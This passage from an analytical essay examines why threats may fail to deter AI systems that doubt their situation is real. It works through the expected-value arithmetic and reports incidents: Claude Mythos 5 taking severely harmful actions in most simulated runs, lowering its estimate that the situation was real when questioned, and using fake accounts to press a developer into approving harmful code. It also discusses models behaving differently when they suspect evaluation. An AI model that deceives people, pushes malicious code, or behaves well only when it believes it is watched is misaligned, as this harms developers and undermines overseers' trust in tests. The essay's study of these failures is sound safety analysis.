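The models' reasoning in these incidents shows how a threat could fail, although nobody threatened them. Punishment matters to an attacker only if he thinks it could happen. If *s* is the probability a system assigns to its situation being real, the threat has a weight of *s* × *arL* in its decision.

In the worked example, an attacker who is sure the threat is real expects to lose 144 from retaliation, and would gain 40 from attacking if there were no threat. A system that estimates only a 5 percent chance that the situation is real expects to lose about 7 (0.05 × 144), which is less than 40, so it attacks. It would be deterred only if it put the chance at 28 percent or more. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 2 percent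 or less.

The calculation assumes that success counts even in a simulation, as it does in a hacking exercise. If success counted for the system only in the real world, doubt about whether the situation was real would reduce its expected gains and losses by the same proportion, and its choice would not change. The danger is greatest when a system pursues its task whether or not the situation is real but treats the punishment as imaginary.

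A larger threat from a government might not overcome an AI system's doubt that the situation is real, because an extravagant threat might make it look even more like a test. If the system is certain that nothing is real, a threat of any size would fail to deter it.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, models misbehaved less when they suspected the scenario was fake, perhaps because they thought someone was judging their conduct. A model in a hacking exercise, by contrast, expects the testers to judge whether it breaks in, so it has little reason to hold back if it also believes that nobody can be hurt.

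It is hard to know why newer models do better. When Anthropic recreated the exercises in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such an action only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

In an incident involving Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew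 they were being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the improvement should shrink or disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.
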